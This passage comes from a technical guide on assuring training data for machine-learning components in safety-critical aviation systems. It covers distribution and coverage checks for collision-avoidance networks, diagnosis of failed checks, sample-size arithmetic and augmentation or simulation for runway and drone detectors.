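| Floor 10⁻⁶, natural logarithm | 0.59 | Fail |
| Floor 10⁻³, natural logarithm | 0.24 | Moderate |
| Floor 10⁻³, logarithm to base 2 | 0.35 | Poor |
| Mist and fog merged into one bin, natural logarithm | 0.17 | Moderate |

Stefani and colleagues write only "log" in their formula, without stating which base their thresholds assume. V is steadier here, changing only from 0.44 to 0.43 when the two bins are merged.

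The bin-coverage rule would reject this data set before anyone calculated a divergence, but the rule is easy to satisfy. If the set contains 1,000 images, adding one fog image fills the last empty bin, gives it a share of about 10⁻³ and lowers the divergence to 0.24, which changes the result from "fail" to "moderate". A minimum count per bin would prevent this. The data quality requirement should also state the bins, the floor, the logarithm and the acceptance limits before the team examines the data.

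### The collision-avoidance results

Stefani and colleagues published these results for the two networks:

| Network and parameter | Assumed target | Bins filled | Divergence | Published V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
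| Horizontal: distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Horizontal: intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

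A team needs to check how the data are distributed, as well as how much of the range they span and how many bins they fill. For relative altitude, the data span 93% of the range and fill almost 90% of the bins, but most rows lie within 500 feet of zero. The assumed normal distribution is much broader, with many more encounters at vertical separations of up to about 2,000 feet.

Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two measures to empty bins, which inflate the divergence, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Under their printed formula for V, a value of 0.1682 means that the squared deviations add up to 0.028. With that sum and a floor of 10⁻⁶, the divergence could not exceed about 0.4, or 0.6 with base-2 logarithms, yet the published figure is 1.0382.

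A possible cause is that χ² was divided by the degrees of freedom as well as the sample size, a step that the paper's discussion describes but its printed formula omits. With 100 bins, and so 99 degrees of freedom, the extra division would make V about ten times smaller. Undoing it raises V to about 1.67 for relative altitude, a clear fail, and to 0.21 for distance to the intruder, which is "moderate" instead of "excellent". For parameters close to their targets, the divergence should be about half of V², and the corrected values fit this in two of four cases. Half of V² is 0.022 for distance to the intruder, against a published divergence of 0.024, and 0.0018 for time to closest approach in the horizontal network, against 0.0019. The match is poor for time to closest approach in the vertical network (0.0001 against 0.0002) and fails for intruder speed, which had 20 bins (0.004 against 0.044),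 so the extra division does not explain every figure. If this reading is right, the "good" rating for relative altitude was reached by comparing a divided V with thresholds from work on the undivided measure.

Even when the calculation is correct, a data set can fail because either the data or the target is wrong. Stefani and colleagues prefer to base the target on real operational data, then on data from a representative simulation, then on a physical argument, and last on expert knowledge or existing standards. If none is available, the team marks the target as undefined. For this demonstration they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. For example, they argue for a normal distribution of vertical speed because aircraft mostly fly at steady rates and seldom at extreme ones.

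They admit that the failures for relative altitude and own vertical speed partly reflect these assumptions, because realistic encounters concentrate at small relative altitudes. Collecting more encounters 2,000 feet apart would improve the score but might make the data less realistic. They suggest replacing the assumed targets with distributions from air traffic surveillance records. A team therefore has to find the cause of a failed check before deciding what to change.

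The networks' advice produced many of the climb and descent rates in the vertical-speed data, because the simulated aircraft followed it automatically from about 30 seconds before closest approach. A retrained network could give different advice and so change the distribution of vertical speeds in the next set of simulations.

### Combinations of parameters

A data set can pass every check on single parameters and still lack important combinations. Suppose the requirements call for half of the runway images to come from far away and half from close up, and for half to come from the left of the centreline and half from the right. If all the distant images come from the left and all the close ones from the right, the data set meets both requirements but lacks two of the four combinations.

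Pairwise coverage requires every value of each parameter to occur with every value of each other parameter. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA expects this level of coverage for ODD parameters. Three-way coverage does the same for every set of three parameters, and full coverage requires every possible combination. For the six parameters of the landing cone, with ten bins each, the numbers are:

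| Level | Combinations to cover | Combinations in one image | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parameters | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Pairs | 1,500 | 15 | 100 |
| Groups of three | 20,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| All six together | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Each extra parameter with ten bins multiplies the count in the last row by ten. The 7,868 LARD images inside the cone could fill at most 0.8% of the million cells. Pairwise coverage is feasible, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a distant runway, a large yaw angle and a steep bank.

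Full coverage is the aim of Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, a study of the vertical network that the team published four months before the distribution study. Its method removes combinations that do not need testing before it counts the rest:

1. **Group parameters.** Engineers merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that this does not hide differences that affect safety. The vertical network has so few parameters that the team skipped this step.
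2. **Analyse dependencies.** They separate relationships that follow from physics from those that they must estimate from data.
3. **Define constraints.** They exclude combinations that are impossible or not critical. Excluding combinations merely because they are unlikely requires the certifier's agreement.
4. **Choose bins.** Parameters that matter more to safety get narrower bins.
5. **Test coverage.** A program counts the cells that contain at least one row and lists the empty ones, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

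The vertical network has 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for time to closest approach and nine for the previous advisory. These combine into 55,296,000 cells. The team then reduced the previous advisory to one bin because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter, and the intruder's vertical speed to one bin because the intruder always flew level in the simulations. That left 192,000 cells.

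The team next removed encounters that could not physically lead to a near mid-air collision, which the study defines as a vertical separation of 100 feet or less. The aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, a near mid-air collision is therefore possible only if the current vertical separation is at most 100 + 53τ feet. At 10 seconds the limit is about 630 feet, and from 26 seconds onwards the whole altitude range of 1,500 feet above or below remains relevant. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

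| | Cells | Cells with data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the constraints | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The 1.97 million rows would have been enough to put ten in each of the 192,000 cells, but simulated flights follow similar paths and fill the same cells repeatedly. The constraints removed more than two-thirds of the cells that contained data, so coverage fell slightly even though the number of cells to fill dropped by 60%.

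Stefani and colleagues maintain that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. The limit on altitude supports this for a level intruder, because it depends only on how fast the aircraft can move. The other reductions are harder to defend. Fixing the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory removed 99.7% of the original cells. If the ODD includes climbing intruders, as the study's own table of ranges does, filling all 76,416 remaining cells would not cover them. The previous advisory is also an input to the network, so a correct response after one advisory does not show that the network will respond correctly after another. The reduction also removes cells in which the aircraft are moving apart, but these aircraft can start to converge if the network gives the wrong advice. A team could keep those cells wherever a collision is still possible under the altitude limit.

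The coverage figures from the two studies are not comparable because they are based on different ODDs, so a coverage percentage should be quoted with its ODD. The April study limits relative altitude to 1,500 feet in either direction and time to 60 seconds, while the August study uses 2,800 feet and 40 seconds. Both studies explain that they aim to demonstrate a process rather than settle the numbers.

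The August study checks distributions before combinations because correcting a distribution requires new data, which changes the combinations present. Adding data to fill rare combinations also changes the distribution. One row for each of the 74,415 empty cells would add less than 4% to the collision-avoidance data. Adding that many images to a set of a few thousand would greatly change its distribution, so the team would have to repeat the distribution check after filling the gaps.

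Stefani and colleagues review three measures that don't use bins, which Hirschle and colleagues compared in 2024. The first draws the smallest convex boundary around all the data points and treats everything inside as covered, so it ignores gaps within the boundary. The second places a sphere around each point, but its result depends on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%. The third, kernel density estimation, spreads each point into a smooth bump and adds the bumps to estimate how dense the data are at any position. Hirschle and colleagues found it the most promising for data with many dimensions, and it can locate thinly covered regions.

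Filling a cell shows only that the team tried those conditions. The network may still give wrong responses in that cell, and nearby inputs within it may produce different responses. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Data that are not simple numbers

The collision-avoidance networks receive a few measured quantities, each with a minimum and a maximum. Cofer considers high-resolution coverage feasible for some systems of this kind but much harder for image-based ones. He suggests that coverage could be measured over scenarios instead of pixels. The LARD records do not include the weather, so they could not be used to measure coverage of haze in this way.

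Stefani and colleagues describe a simpler check of combinations in the ForMuLA project, which cross-tabulated mission types with operating environments and judged the result by eye. This can work for a small table, but it gives a certifier no numerical limit to verify.

The MLEAP project tested a wider range of methods on tables, images and speech. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but found no method that could isolate even some of them. Most of the methods were designed for other purposes and measured these properties only indirectly. The results remained "fuzzy" and required careful expert analysis, and no single tool was enough for any problem. The speech experiments produced no useful results.

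Galibert and colleagues recommend using both the ODD and the trained model to assess a data set. The team uses the ODD to decide what data to collect before training, then checks the trained model's errors for conditions that no listed parameter describes. If a runway detector repeatedly fails on wet concrete, for example, the team may need to add surface wetness as a parameter.

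## Deciding whether to change the data, the requirements or the architecture

When a data set fails a check, either the data or the requirement may be wrong. Collecting more data immediately can waste a lot of work, so the team should first find the cause of the failure and work out whether more data could remove it. It can then weigh data collection against changing the operating conditions or the architecture.

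### Finding the cause

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard formula in requirements engineering, *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*. It means that if the assumptions *D* about the environment hold, a system that follows specification *S* meets requirements *R*. For a learned component, *S* includes the choice of data and the configuration of the model. A failed test can mean that the assumptions are incomplete, the requirements are vague or unrealistic, or the specification does not achieve them. The respective repairs are to state the missing assumption, rewrite the requirement, or change the data, the model or the system around it.

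Bennaceur and colleagues searched a driving simulator for situations in which an automated braking system failed to brake properly for a pedestrian. The failures involved small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. Before diagnosing the failures, the researchers set aside spurious ones, which occur outside the intended operating conditions. They took extreme fog as a sign that the stated conditions needed a clearer limit. A team could misuse this filter by declaring any inconvenient failure out of scope, so it should set the limits before it runs the tests.

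A failed data check can have at least five causes: a wrong target distribution, an unsuitable source, a missing parameter, too few data, or a function that the model cannot perform. The target distribution is the easiest to examine because that takes no new data. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) describes a hypothetical system that finds a receiver aircraft in a refuelling tanker's camera images. The system must work under clear and cloudy skies. The engineers turn this requirement into four lighting conditions, such as a sunny morning and a cloudy afternoon, and require each to make up 25% of the images. They do not base these equal shares on how often tankers refuel in each condition, so a data set could fail because it resembles real operations. The check may also fail because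 the engineers sort the images by mean brightness, which cannot separate a sunny morning from an equally bright afternoon.

Next, the team should ask whether its source can produce the missing condition. Google Earth Studio could not produce realistic night images, however many the runway team generated. A source may also produce the condition unrealistically. One sign is a detector that performs well on generated images of haze but badly on real ones. De Cacqueray and colleagues point out that customers in military projects may be unable to share operational details. The developer then has little real data and possibly the wrong ODD, so a data set can pass every check and still not match the conditions of the missions.

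A missing parameter shows up as errors that cluster under a condition the ODD does not mention, such as a wet runway. Too few data and a function that the model cannot perform are harder to tell apart, because the model makes errors in a listed condition either way. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, distinguish three sources of error that help here:

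- Approximation error arises when even the best model of the chosen type cannot represent the function.
- Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs.
- Optimisation error arises when the training algorithm settles on a solution that is not the best available.

They also define the Bayes risk, the smallest average error that any predictor could achieve from the given inputs.

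If the labels are correct, the team can compare the model's errors on its training data with its errors on new data from the same condition. A model that does well on the training data and badly on new data will probably improve with more data. If it does badly on both, the team should try another training run or another type of model. If several types of model fail, the inputs may not contain the information the function needs.

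Cappi and colleagues had to decide how to handle parallel runways in a vision-based landing system. An object detector can find several runways in an image, but without further support it can hardly select the one on which the aircraft must land. The choice depends on the landing clearance, which the camera does not record, so more images of parallel runways would not help. The team restricted the operational design domain (ODD) to positions that lie inside only one runway's approach cone. They could instead have changed the architecture to take the assigned runway as an extra input.

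### What individual data points show

Kaakai, Adibhatla, Pai and Escorihuela categorize data by their position relative to the operational design domain. This helps with diagnosis because errors in each category suggest a different cause.

| Category | Position relative to the ODD | What a problem there suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside, with correct values | Too few data, or a model that cannot perform the function |
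| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its limit | Too few data near that limit |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner, with several parameters at their limits | Too few data for that combination |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that lies outside the intended function | Ranges that ignore dependencies between parameters |
| Outlier | Outside | Irrelevant data, or an ODD that is too narrow |
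| Inlier | Inside only because of an error in handling the data | A wrong unit, scale or label |
| Novelty | Inside according to the listed parameters, but should be outside | A missing parameter |

Suppose the runway team never intended its system to handle glare from wet concrete. An image of a wet runway taken on a clear day after rain meets the daylight restriction, so it counts as novelty. Once the team has added surface wetness as a parameter, it must decide which values the system has to handle.

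Outliers can show that the stated conditions are too narrow. Kaakai and colleagues attribute this to an error in the requirements, poor data collection or a lack of knowledge, and they want developers to analyse outliers to decide whether the ODD should change. Before a team discards the 4,344 LARD images outside the landing cone, for example, it should check whether real approaches reach those positions.

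Inliers are easy to miss. If someone records a distance of 9,000 metres as 9,000 feet, an aircraft 4.9 nautical miles away appears to be 1.5 nautical miles away, inside the cone. The image is then counted in the wrong bin, and the detector may seem to fail at close range. The team should correct the record and repeat the check before considering any other change.

The category also affects whether a runtime monitor can help. Input checks on the listed parameters cannot detect novelty, but a monitor may still catch its effect if the model's output leaves the permitted range. For inliers, which are also hard to detect in operation, Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking against independent inputs.

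A data point's category depends on the layer. A night image is an outlier for a model that works only by day, but it can be nominal for a constituent that also has an infrared camera. The constituent then needs a way to route night images around the daylight model. Categorizing data points will not reveal a wrong target distribution, because every point in a badly proportioned data set may be nominal.

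### Whether more data can close the gap

Suppose that a detector must miss the runway in fewer than 1 in 1,000 landings in haze. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability that it makes no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the team needs enough error-free tests to bring this probability down to 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

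For *p* = 0.001, *n* is 2,995, or about 3,000. If haze occurs in 2% of landings and each landing counts as one sample, the team must record about 3,000 / 0.02 = 150,000 landings. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each land four times a day would take just over a year. Any errors increase the number:

| Errors in the test | Independent samples in haze | Recorded landings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | About 150,000 |
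| 1 | About 4,740 | About 237,000 |
| 2 | About 6,300 | About 315,000 |

The team should plan for some errors in testing, because even a detector with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without an error.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The samples are independent. All the images from one approach count as roughly one sample, and repeated landings on one runway may also count for less than their number suggests.
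- Within the condition, the samples follow the distribution that the system will meet in service. Flying to a few hazy airports would shorten the collection, but the result might hold only for those airports.
- The team fixed the model, the definition of an error and the number of tests in advance, and did not use the test data in development.
- The labels are accurate enough to expose every error.

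Delseny and colleagues warn that samples may not be independent or come from one distribution in practice, and that probability estimates can then mislead, especially for rare events. They also show why a general mathematical bound cannot replace separate test data. One such bound uses a measure of the model's complexity to limit the gap between its error on training data and its error in operation. For a complexity of 100,000 and a gap of about 10⁻⁵, the bound requires at least 10¹⁵ training samples, so they consider the approach intractable.

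The amount of data needed depends heavily on the required error rate. If the limit of 1 in 1,000 applied to all landings together, the detector could miss the runway in 5% of hazy landings, because 5% of 2% is 0.1%, but this would leave no allowance for errors in other conditions. Showing a rate below 5% takes 59 error-free samples in haze, so the team would need about 3,000 recorded landings instead of 150,000. Using only 3,000 would be hard to defend if a missed runway is more dangerous in haze, when the pilots also see less. The team therefore needs a decision from the safety assessment on whether the limit applies to each condition or only to the average.

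*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* shows how such a limit can follow from a hazard. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots also watch for the signs, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor and allows it at most once in 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of the possible failures then allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs missed by the learned component. The target for each sign is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight. By the formula above, demonstrating this rate would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss. The system examines 12 images per encounter, but these do not count as 12 independent samples because fog that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the others.

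### Choosing between the changes

Severity and exposure, which is how often the system meets the condition, determine how much evidence the team needs. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that fails once in 1,000 attempts. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city where it meets one pedestrian a minute, but only 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. The same detector might be acceptable on country roads and unacceptable in the city.

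A condition with low exposure can still have high operational value. One reason Cappi and colleagues give for vision-based landing is the prospect of flying with a single pilot, who may be unable to handle every task during a landing. A system that works only in clear daylight would leave that pilot without help at night. The value of a condition is what users would lose if the system did not work in it, so the team should ask operators about that loss rather than infer it from frequency alone.

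Changing the requirements or the architecture also takes time and money. Narrowing the ODD takes few engineering hours at first, but someone must then change procedures or provide another function for the excluded cases. A new architecture can require a new safety assessment. If data collection takes a long time and conditions change quickly, as de Cacqueray and colleagues expect in military operations, the data may be out of date by the time the team has enough.

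An exclusion works only if the crew or the system can recognise the boundary in time. They can tell whether it is day from the time and the aircraft's position, but a crew cannot plan a flight around a minimum image contrast that they can measure only on final approach. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* explains that performance may drop outside the ODD without creating a safety problem. The team still needs to know what the system will do there.

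The choice also depends on who has the authority to make each change. A data team can collect more images, for example, but it cannot prohibit landings in haze. The certifier must also accept any change to the approved conditions or to the evidence. The choices in the following table are based on the causes and criteria above, not on a standard.

| Finding | First choice | When to choose something else | Who must agree |
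|---|---|---|---|
| Error in handling the data | Correct the data and repeat the check | If the original values are lost, collect the data again | Data team |
| Target distribution has no sound basis | Derive a new target from operational records | If there are no records, set a sample size and error limit for each part of the range | System engineers and safety assessors |
| Missing parameter | Add it to the ODD and label the data with it | If nobody can measure it in flight, add a sensor or change the architecture | System engineers |
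| Source cannot supply the condition | Add another source | If the condition has little value and a recognisable boundary, exclude it | Data team for the source; system engineers for an exclusion |
| Too few data, but enough are obtainable | Collect them | If the delay is too costly and the boundary is recognisable, exclude the condition until the data arrive | Project managers and system engineers |
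| Too few data, and enough are out of reach | Have another function handle the condition | If the condition has little value and a recognisable boundary, exclude it | System engineers and safety assessors |
| Model cannot perform the function | Change the model or its inputs | If no alternative works, give the function to a conventional component or exclude the condition | Machine-learning team for the model; system engineers for the rest |

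A team may combine these choices, as the runway team did when it narrowed the ODD and later added a second image source. Temporarily excluding conditions from the ODD lets work continue, provided that the system engineers accept the exclusion and the team states what evidence it would need to lift it.

If no acceptable change exists, the team should not use the learned component for that function. Relaxing the error-rate requirement until the available data are sufficient would not reduce the hazard.

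### Published loops and when to stop

Stefani and colleagues propose a loop that takes the ODD and a data set as fixed inputs. The team first checks whether the data follow the target distributions, then whether they contain the required combinations of parameters. If either check fails, the team adds data and starts again. The distribution check passes once every bin contains data and both distribution measures are within their limits. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that these limits must reflect each parameter's importance to safety before they can support a formal certification argument.

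This loop has no exit if the team cannot obtain the data. It also has no step for correcting the target after a failed check, even though the study attributes two of its own failures partly to the assumed targets. A team that followed the diagram literally would keep adding data to match those targets.

Cappi and colleagues allow a return to the system ODD or the constituent's architecture, which covers cases where more data cannot help. But they give no criteria for choosing between the two, and they do not explain how they judged that the image generator's limits were not critical. They also do not say who decides if negotiation with the system's engineers ends in disagreement, or how many rounds of negotiation are reasonable.

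Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from the safety argument instead of the data set. In his causal model, a limitation in the training data or design of a machine-learning model leaves it with an insufficiency. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output. The error leads to a safety-related failure if later processing does not catch it. For example, a detector trained without haze may rely on sharp runway edges. On a hazy approach, it may put the bounding box around the runway in the wrong place, and the system may then miscalculate the aircraft's position.

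Burton expresses the safety requirement as a contract:

for every input *i*, *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *A* is the set of assumptions about the operating conditions, *G* is the set of guarantees that the output must meet, and *M* is the learned system, including its post-processing. Nobody can prove that the guarantees hold for every input, so he accepts a system if they hold with at least a specified probability, weighted by how often each input occurs. Narrowing the ODD changes *A*, revising the performance requirements changes *G*, and retraining or redesigning the system changes *M*.

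The evidence for the contract comes from measured failure rates, tests of particular weaknesses in the model, and measures that catch errors during operation. In Burton's approach, developers change the design if this evidence is insufficient. They can redefine the operating context, choose another machine-learning technique, revise the criteria for the training data, or improve the architecture, and then they collect evidence again. This approach is broader than a coverage loop because developers also evaluate the trained model and the measures around it.

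Burton ends the cycle when the argument is "sufficiently convincing". The acceptance criteria make part of that judgement numerical, but developers can never know the exact distribution of inputs for a complex system such as a self-driving car, so the measured failure rate remains an approximation. He expects that many applications will need a narrower set of scenarios or lower demands on the function's availability to reach a convincing argument. He does not say when a team should stop seeking more evidence and accept those restrictions. A year earlier, Delseny and colleagues had listed a related open challenge, which was to determine which criteria should close the loop when training adds behaviour that the specification did not foresee.

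Repeating the test until a version passes is unsafe because each attempt adds another chance of passing by luck. A detector with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-sample test. If the team makes five attempts, each with a fresh test set and a new version that is no better, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The team should agree in advance with the system engineers and safety assessors on the number of attempts, the deadline for collecting data, and the exclusion or alternative function that will apply if the data still fall short. It should also keep the results of failed attempts in the change record so that the certifier can consider them when judging the successful one.

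## Extending the data set

A team can extend its data set by recording new data, resampling existing data, transforming existing recordings (augmentation), or generating data with a simulator or an image model. New recordings usually cost the most, but only they add independent observations of the real world.

### Recording more data and resampling

Targeted collection means recording the conditions that the data check showed were missing. Because flights are expensive, the team first needs to know which conditions matter most. Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues estimated this with the flight simulator X-Plane in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (2021). They trained runway detectors on simulated approaches to Lisbon airport and varied one parameter at a time. Changes in time of day, cloud cover and aircraft attitude had moderate effects. Moving to Paris-Orly lowered the scores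 far more, and at Hamad International Airport in Qatar the detectors kept only a fraction of their original score. Training on a single airport probably exaggerates the effect, but the result suggests that a small flight budget should go to more airports before more approaches to the same one.

Real recordings also have faults. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) used images taken from an aircraft at 27 US airports. The images of each airport looked much alike. A program calculated the labels from GPS positions, so poor calibration or a cloud in front of the runway could make them wrong. Some conditions, such as a close encounter with another aircraft, are too dangerous to record on purpose.

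Resampling changes how often the existing data appear. In the earlier visibility example, a set of 1,000 images would have 30 in mist and none in fog, while the target shares are 10% and 5%. If the team discards images to match the target, its 30 mist images limit the set to 300. It would keep 285 images and still lack 15 in fog. It could instead repeat the mist images, which gives mist more weight during training but adds no new misty landings. In a test set, repeated images would only inflate the apparent sample size.

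### Augmentation

EASA counts data as synthetic if a computer generated them, or if they went through a processing step that the operational system does not have. It distinguishes three classes of synthetic data. Class 1 covers basic transformations of real data, such as scaling or brightening an image. Class 2 covers more advanced transformations, such as pasting a person onto a different background. Class 3 covers data generated fully or mostly by a computer, for example with a game engine.

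Researchers at the German Aerospace Center compared the three classes in *Filling the Gaps* (2024). Their detector looks for people on the ground so that a drone can choose a safe landing site. They trained it on 1,154 real images from altitudes below 70 metres and tried to fill the gap between 70 and 103 metres with each class in turn. They kept 588 real images from the higher altitudes for testing.

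The researchers measured average precision, which combines the share of the detector's boxes that are correct with the share of people it finds, and has a maximum of 1. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of their combined area. Without synthetic data, the detector scored 0.56 below 70 metres and 0.27 above. For Class 1, the researchers shrank low-altitude images until people looked as small as they would from higher up, which raised the score above 70 metres from 0.27 to 0.44. Small amounts of Class 2 or Class 3 data helped slightly, but larger amounts had no effect or lowered the score.

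The classes ranked differently in a second test, in which the researchers trained detectors on synthetic images alone and tested them on 60 real images from another data set. Class 2 did best, Class 3 came slightly behind, and Class 1 scored half as high as Class 2. The researchers attribute the change to the original images all showing the same grassy park, which made the shrunken copies closely resemble the first test set. The score of 0.44 is therefore evidence only about higher altitudes over that park, and a wider ODD would need tests elsewhere. Class 1 also works only when the missing condition can be computed from an existing one, so it can imitate higher altitudes by shrinking images but cannot show a different place.

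### Correcting object positions in a drone-detection project

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) describes a ground system that detects drones entering a sensitive area. A radar locates objects, and a camera with a learned detector confirms what they are. The constituent ODD requires objects to be uniformly distributed along both axes of the image, but in the original data 70% of them were in a narrow area at the centre. A detector trained on these data could learn to associate drones with the centre and miss one entering from the side.

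The radar would normally point the camera at the object, so central positions may be common in service. The team considered the radar too unreliable to depend on and kept the uniform target. Recording enough new data would have taken many drones, programmed to fly several kinds of intrusion, and all the images from one intrusion depend on each other. The team therefore wrote a program to move the objects:

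1. It takes an image 1,080 pixels high and 1,920 wide and reads the object's position.
2. It surrounds the image with others to make a larger picture. The published listing adds seven background images, while the accompanying explanation repeats the image nine times, which would fill a three-by-three grid.
3. It recalculates the object's position in the larger picture.
4. It picks a random window of 640 by 640 pixels that contains the object and cuts it out.
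5. It saves the new image in the extended data set.

In the team's example, a drone near the centre of the original, at row 486 and column 921, moves to row 486 and column 510 of the crop, towards the bottom right. If every window that contains the drone is equally likely, the drone's position in the crop is uniformly distributed wherever it was in the original. The surrounding images are necessary because placing a drone at the bottom of the crop takes 640 rows of pixels above it, and a drone at the exact centre of the original has only 540. The program resizes nothing, so the objects keep their sizes, which already met the ODD.

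The method can introduce a new bias. If the drone is centred in the original image, the crop includes a seam between two images only when the drone is within 100 pixels of the crop's top or bottom. A detector could learn to associate seams with drones, and testing for this would require real images of off-centre drones. If the window must contain the whole drone, the crops will also never show a drone partly outside the frame, which is how an intruder first appears.

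The team also combined samples of 320 by 320 pixels into mosaics of four, with slight changes in brightness and geometry. It rotated and mirrored drones, placed them against other backgrounds, and made images with up to four drones. The final data set was more than three times the size of the original.

These steps corrected the positions and varied the backgrounds, but they added no new weather, drone models or independent flights. Darkening a sunny image does not add the clouds or soft shadows of an overcast day. Rotating a drone does not make it a different model, and three crops from one flight do not count as three independent flights.

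Augmentation also affects how the team divides the data. Belcaid and colleagues list the split into training, validation and test sets as the last step, after augmentation. Suppose augmentation replaces each original image with three new ones, and a random 20% of the new images go into the test set. The chance that a test image has at least one counterpart from the same original outside the test set is then 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The team can avoid this overlap by assigning all images from a flight to the same set before augmenting them.

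### Combining simulators

The original LARD runway images came from one generator, Google Earth Studio. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revises the ODD and uses five sources: the virtual globes Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS, and the simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. Every source receives the same list of aircraft positions, so the versions of a scene differ mainly in how they look.

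The sources place the same runway at slightly different coordinates, and an error of a few metres at a corner makes a label unusable. The team therefore rendered every runway threshold from directly above in each source, located the corners in the image and calculated their coordinates. It planned roughly 30,000 images per source but kept only about 110,000 in total, discarding about a quarter because, for example, the camera was inside a hill or the runway markings were missing. Mountain airports may lose more images, so a team should repeat its coverage check after the clean-up.

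Bougacha and colleagues then trained eleven detectors with the same design and settings. They trained five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. They tested the detectors on airports absent from the training data. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth did best. The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane images but poorly on others, which the team attributes to overfitting to X-Plane's runway models and textures. The ArcGIS and Bing Maps detectors transferred well to each other's images, since both sources drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain.

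The full mixture also contains far more images than any single source, so its advantage may come partly from volume. Volume is a less likely explanation for the X-Plane result, because the single-source sets came from the same list of scenes. A more serious limitation is that all the test images in this comparison were synthetic, and the full-mixture detector had been trained on images from every source in the test. Testing a detector on a source left out of its training is closer to using it with a real camera, and detectors tested this way usually scored below the full-mixture detector. The team also included only good weather because some of the sources cannot simulate anything else, so the additional sources did not yet extend the data to fog or night.

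### Training on data just outside the ODD

Bougacha and colleagues also tested whether a detector benefits from training on runways just outside the ODD. They call a runway "Extended ODD" if at least one parameter of the aircraft's position or attitude exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. They trained one detector to find only runways inside the ODD and another to find both kinds.

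The main score is mean average precision (mAP). Because there is only one type of object to detect, mAP equals average precision, here averaged over several thresholds for the overlap between boxes. The team also defined an extended version, e-mAP, which is the highest score across all possible selections of near-boundary runways as additional targets. Missing a near-boundary runway therefore doesn't lower a detector's score, and finding one lowers it little or not at all.

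| Result on the test set | Trained on in-ODD runways | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| mAP, only in-ODD runways count | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| mAP, both kinds count | 0.650 | 0.694 |
| e-mAP | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| Near-boundary runways detected, out of 8,178 | 4,632 | 7,808 |
| Boxes drawn | 80,002 | 100,504 |

The in-ODD score fell from 0.697 to 0.627 largely because a box around a near-boundary runway counts as a false alarm, even if it fits perfectly. The detector trained on both in-ODD and near-boundary runways drew about 20,500 more boxes. The two detectors score almost the same when boxes around near-boundary runways are not penalised. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the detector became worse at finding runways inside the ODD. A separate count of missed in-ODD runways would show whether it did.

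Whether the extra boxes matter depends on the rest of the system. If an aircraft drifts slightly out of the approach cone, it is useful to keep detecting its runway. But at an airport with parallel runways, the runway near the boundary may be the one next to the assigned runway, and a later stage could select the wrong box. The team has to decide in the safety assessment which case matters more. It should not use e-mAP as an acceptance limit, because e-mAP is calculated using the targets that are most favourable once the detector has produced its results.

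### Generating data where coverage is thin

Bougacha and colleagues drew their aircraft positions at random within the ODD. Coverage-driven generation instead simulates conditions missing from the data. Stefani and colleagues propose converting each empty cell in their coverage check back into physical values, such as an altitude difference and a climb rate, and simulating the encounter they describe.

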